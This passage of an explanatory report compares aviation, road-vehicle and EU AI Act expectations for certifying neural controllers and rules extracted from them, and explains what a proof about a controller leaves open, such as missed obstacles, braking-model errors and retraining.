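The draft of ED-324 had attracted about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists it as under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target date of June 2027 for a study of how the standard would have to change for reinforcement learning.

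On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic. An extracted tree contains explicit rules but is learned from data, so its developer may have to consider the guidance for both symbolic AI and machine learning. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

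The formal rules are less advanced. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes NPA 2025-07, a November 2025 proposal on how to establish that an AI system is trustworthy. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal was to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

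In a conference paper addressed to other authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI-based tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, a bug in the extraction program does no harm if an engineer verifies the finished tree and then runs that tree. If the tree instead serves as an explanation of the network and nobody checks it against the network, the reader has to trust the extraction program.

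The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods, not a list of evidence that an applicant must provide. It favours starting with low-risk uses and working with industry standards. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in use. NASA's damage-adaptive flight controller was a learning system.

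### What the road standards ask for

Two standards for road vehicles use safety cases more explicitly. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for products that drive themselves without human supervision, requires the developer to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. It does not prescribe a technology or method of proof, but the developer has to state the claims, give the evidence and address the ways the argument could be wrong. The safety case also has to remain valid after deployment, so the developer monitors measurements that would show whether an assumption no longer holds.

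ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles more generally. It extends two older standards, one on faults in electrical and electronic systems and one on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. It calls for an argument that the AI is safe enough, supported by evidence from its data, development and testing. Explainability can support that argument, but neither standard requires a controller to be readable.

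The table compares the expectations in each document. None of them requires a mathematical proof for every controller or treats a high agreement rate as a substitute for evidence about the network.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Explanations | Proofs | Rules extracted from a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, second issue | Published guidance | Required, to suit each audience | One possible kind of evidence | Possible as explanations; the use of a surrogate adds uncertainty to account for |
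| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Not the focus | Not the focus | No special role in the published outline |
| FAA roadmap | Published plan | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | No specific role |
| UL 4600 | Published standard | Left to the developer's argument | Left to the developer's argument | Acceptable only as far as the argument justifies them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | Can support the argument | Can support the argument | Acceptable only as far as the argument justifies them |

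A developer can therefore try to use a proof about the rule-based approximation in place of one about the network, particularly under the two road standards. The assessor would naturally ask how the proof carries over to the network.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Papers on rule extraction often cite Article 13 of the EU AI Act as a reason to make controllers readable. The article requires high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a grid operator.

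Most of Article 13 concerns the instructions for use. These must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and robustness, known circumstances that could create risks, and arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. The article does not require a mathematical proof or any particular form of explanation, such as a decision tree or a surrogate.

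It does require the instructions to be correct and complete, including any extracted rules they contain. In the power-grid study, instructions based on the extracted tree would have misled an operator about what the network responds to. A provider who includes such rules would do well to state how often, and in which situations, the network departs from them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

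Article 13 does not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. For cars, and for the parts of aviation that the Act covers, the Act leaves the requirements to sector law. EU institutions must take the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 13, into account when they write new rules for those sectors. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements for the areas of aviation named in Article 108. A drone manufacturer would therefore find its detailed obligations in aviation rules, and a car manufacturer in vehicle-approval rules.

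By contrast, a neural network that reroutes power on a grid to prevent overloads could be subject to Article 13 itself from December 2027, because the Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

### What a proof about the controller leaves open

The delivery robot can still hit things even if the evidence about its controller is perfect, whether it runs a verified tree or a network with a valid proof.

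The sensor may miss some obstacles, such as glass doors that are almost invisible to it. If it misses one in 10,000 and the robot has to brake for 50 obstacles a day, the robot will hit something about once every 200 days. Improving the controller's proof cannot reduce that rate. EASA wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the designer has established the system's performance. This can detect darkness or heavy rain, but not a missed obstacle that produces the same sensor reading as an empty pavement.

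The physics model may be wrong. If the rain sensor fails and the brakes achieve only 1 m/s² on wet pavement, the robot needs 1.13 metres to stop. If it has only 0.75 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 0.87 metres per second. Smaller differences between the model and the machine are normal. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) lists signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration as reasons to expect conditions in use to differ from those in training. A proof for one robot with new brakes may not cover other robots from the same production line unless the engineer has allowed for the full range of braking performance.

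The specification may be incomplete. For example, "never hit a stationary obstacle" allows a robot to stop on a tram line or never move at all. Human review is a weak safeguard against such gaps, given the affirmation bias that Siu and colleagues found.

Written law can supply some of the missing requirements. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* describes a product that translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules and checks a vehicle's behaviour against them. The manufacturer says this produces "deterministic evidence" for European vehicle approval. Such rules are easier to justify than rules extracted from a neural controller because each has a legal source. But a deterministic check, which always gives the same verdict on the same log, can't assess dangerous situations missing from that log, and traffic law doesn't cover every way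 to cause an accident.

Developers may also retrain a model when they obtain new data, which raises new certification questions, as Military & Aerospace Electronics points out. The consequences for extracted rules depend on how they are used. If the rules replaced the network, retraining the network doesn't affect the system's behavior until someone extracts and installs a new tree. A guard's proof also remains valid, though the guard may intervene more often. A proof by proxy needs a new demonstration of equivalence or a new error bound. An explanation needs a new comparison with the network, and people who learned the old rules may need retraining.

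Test results don't automatically carry over to a corrected network either. If 299 runs succeed and the 300th reveals a fault, an engineer who corrects the network cannot count the earlier runs towards a 1% limit for the new version, because a different controller produced them.

Even an unchanged network may need new evidence. EASA's concept paper describes a function approved for one airport that an operator wants to use at another. The developer can reuse some of the earlier evidence, but must account for the new operating conditions, check the data again, repeat much of the verification and review the explanation methods. If only the computer that runs the model changes, most of the evidence about learning remains valid, and the new work concerns the implementation. An extracted tree needs similar treatment. Its rules will be the same at the new airport, but the aircraft may spend more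 time in states where nobody has compared the tree with the network.
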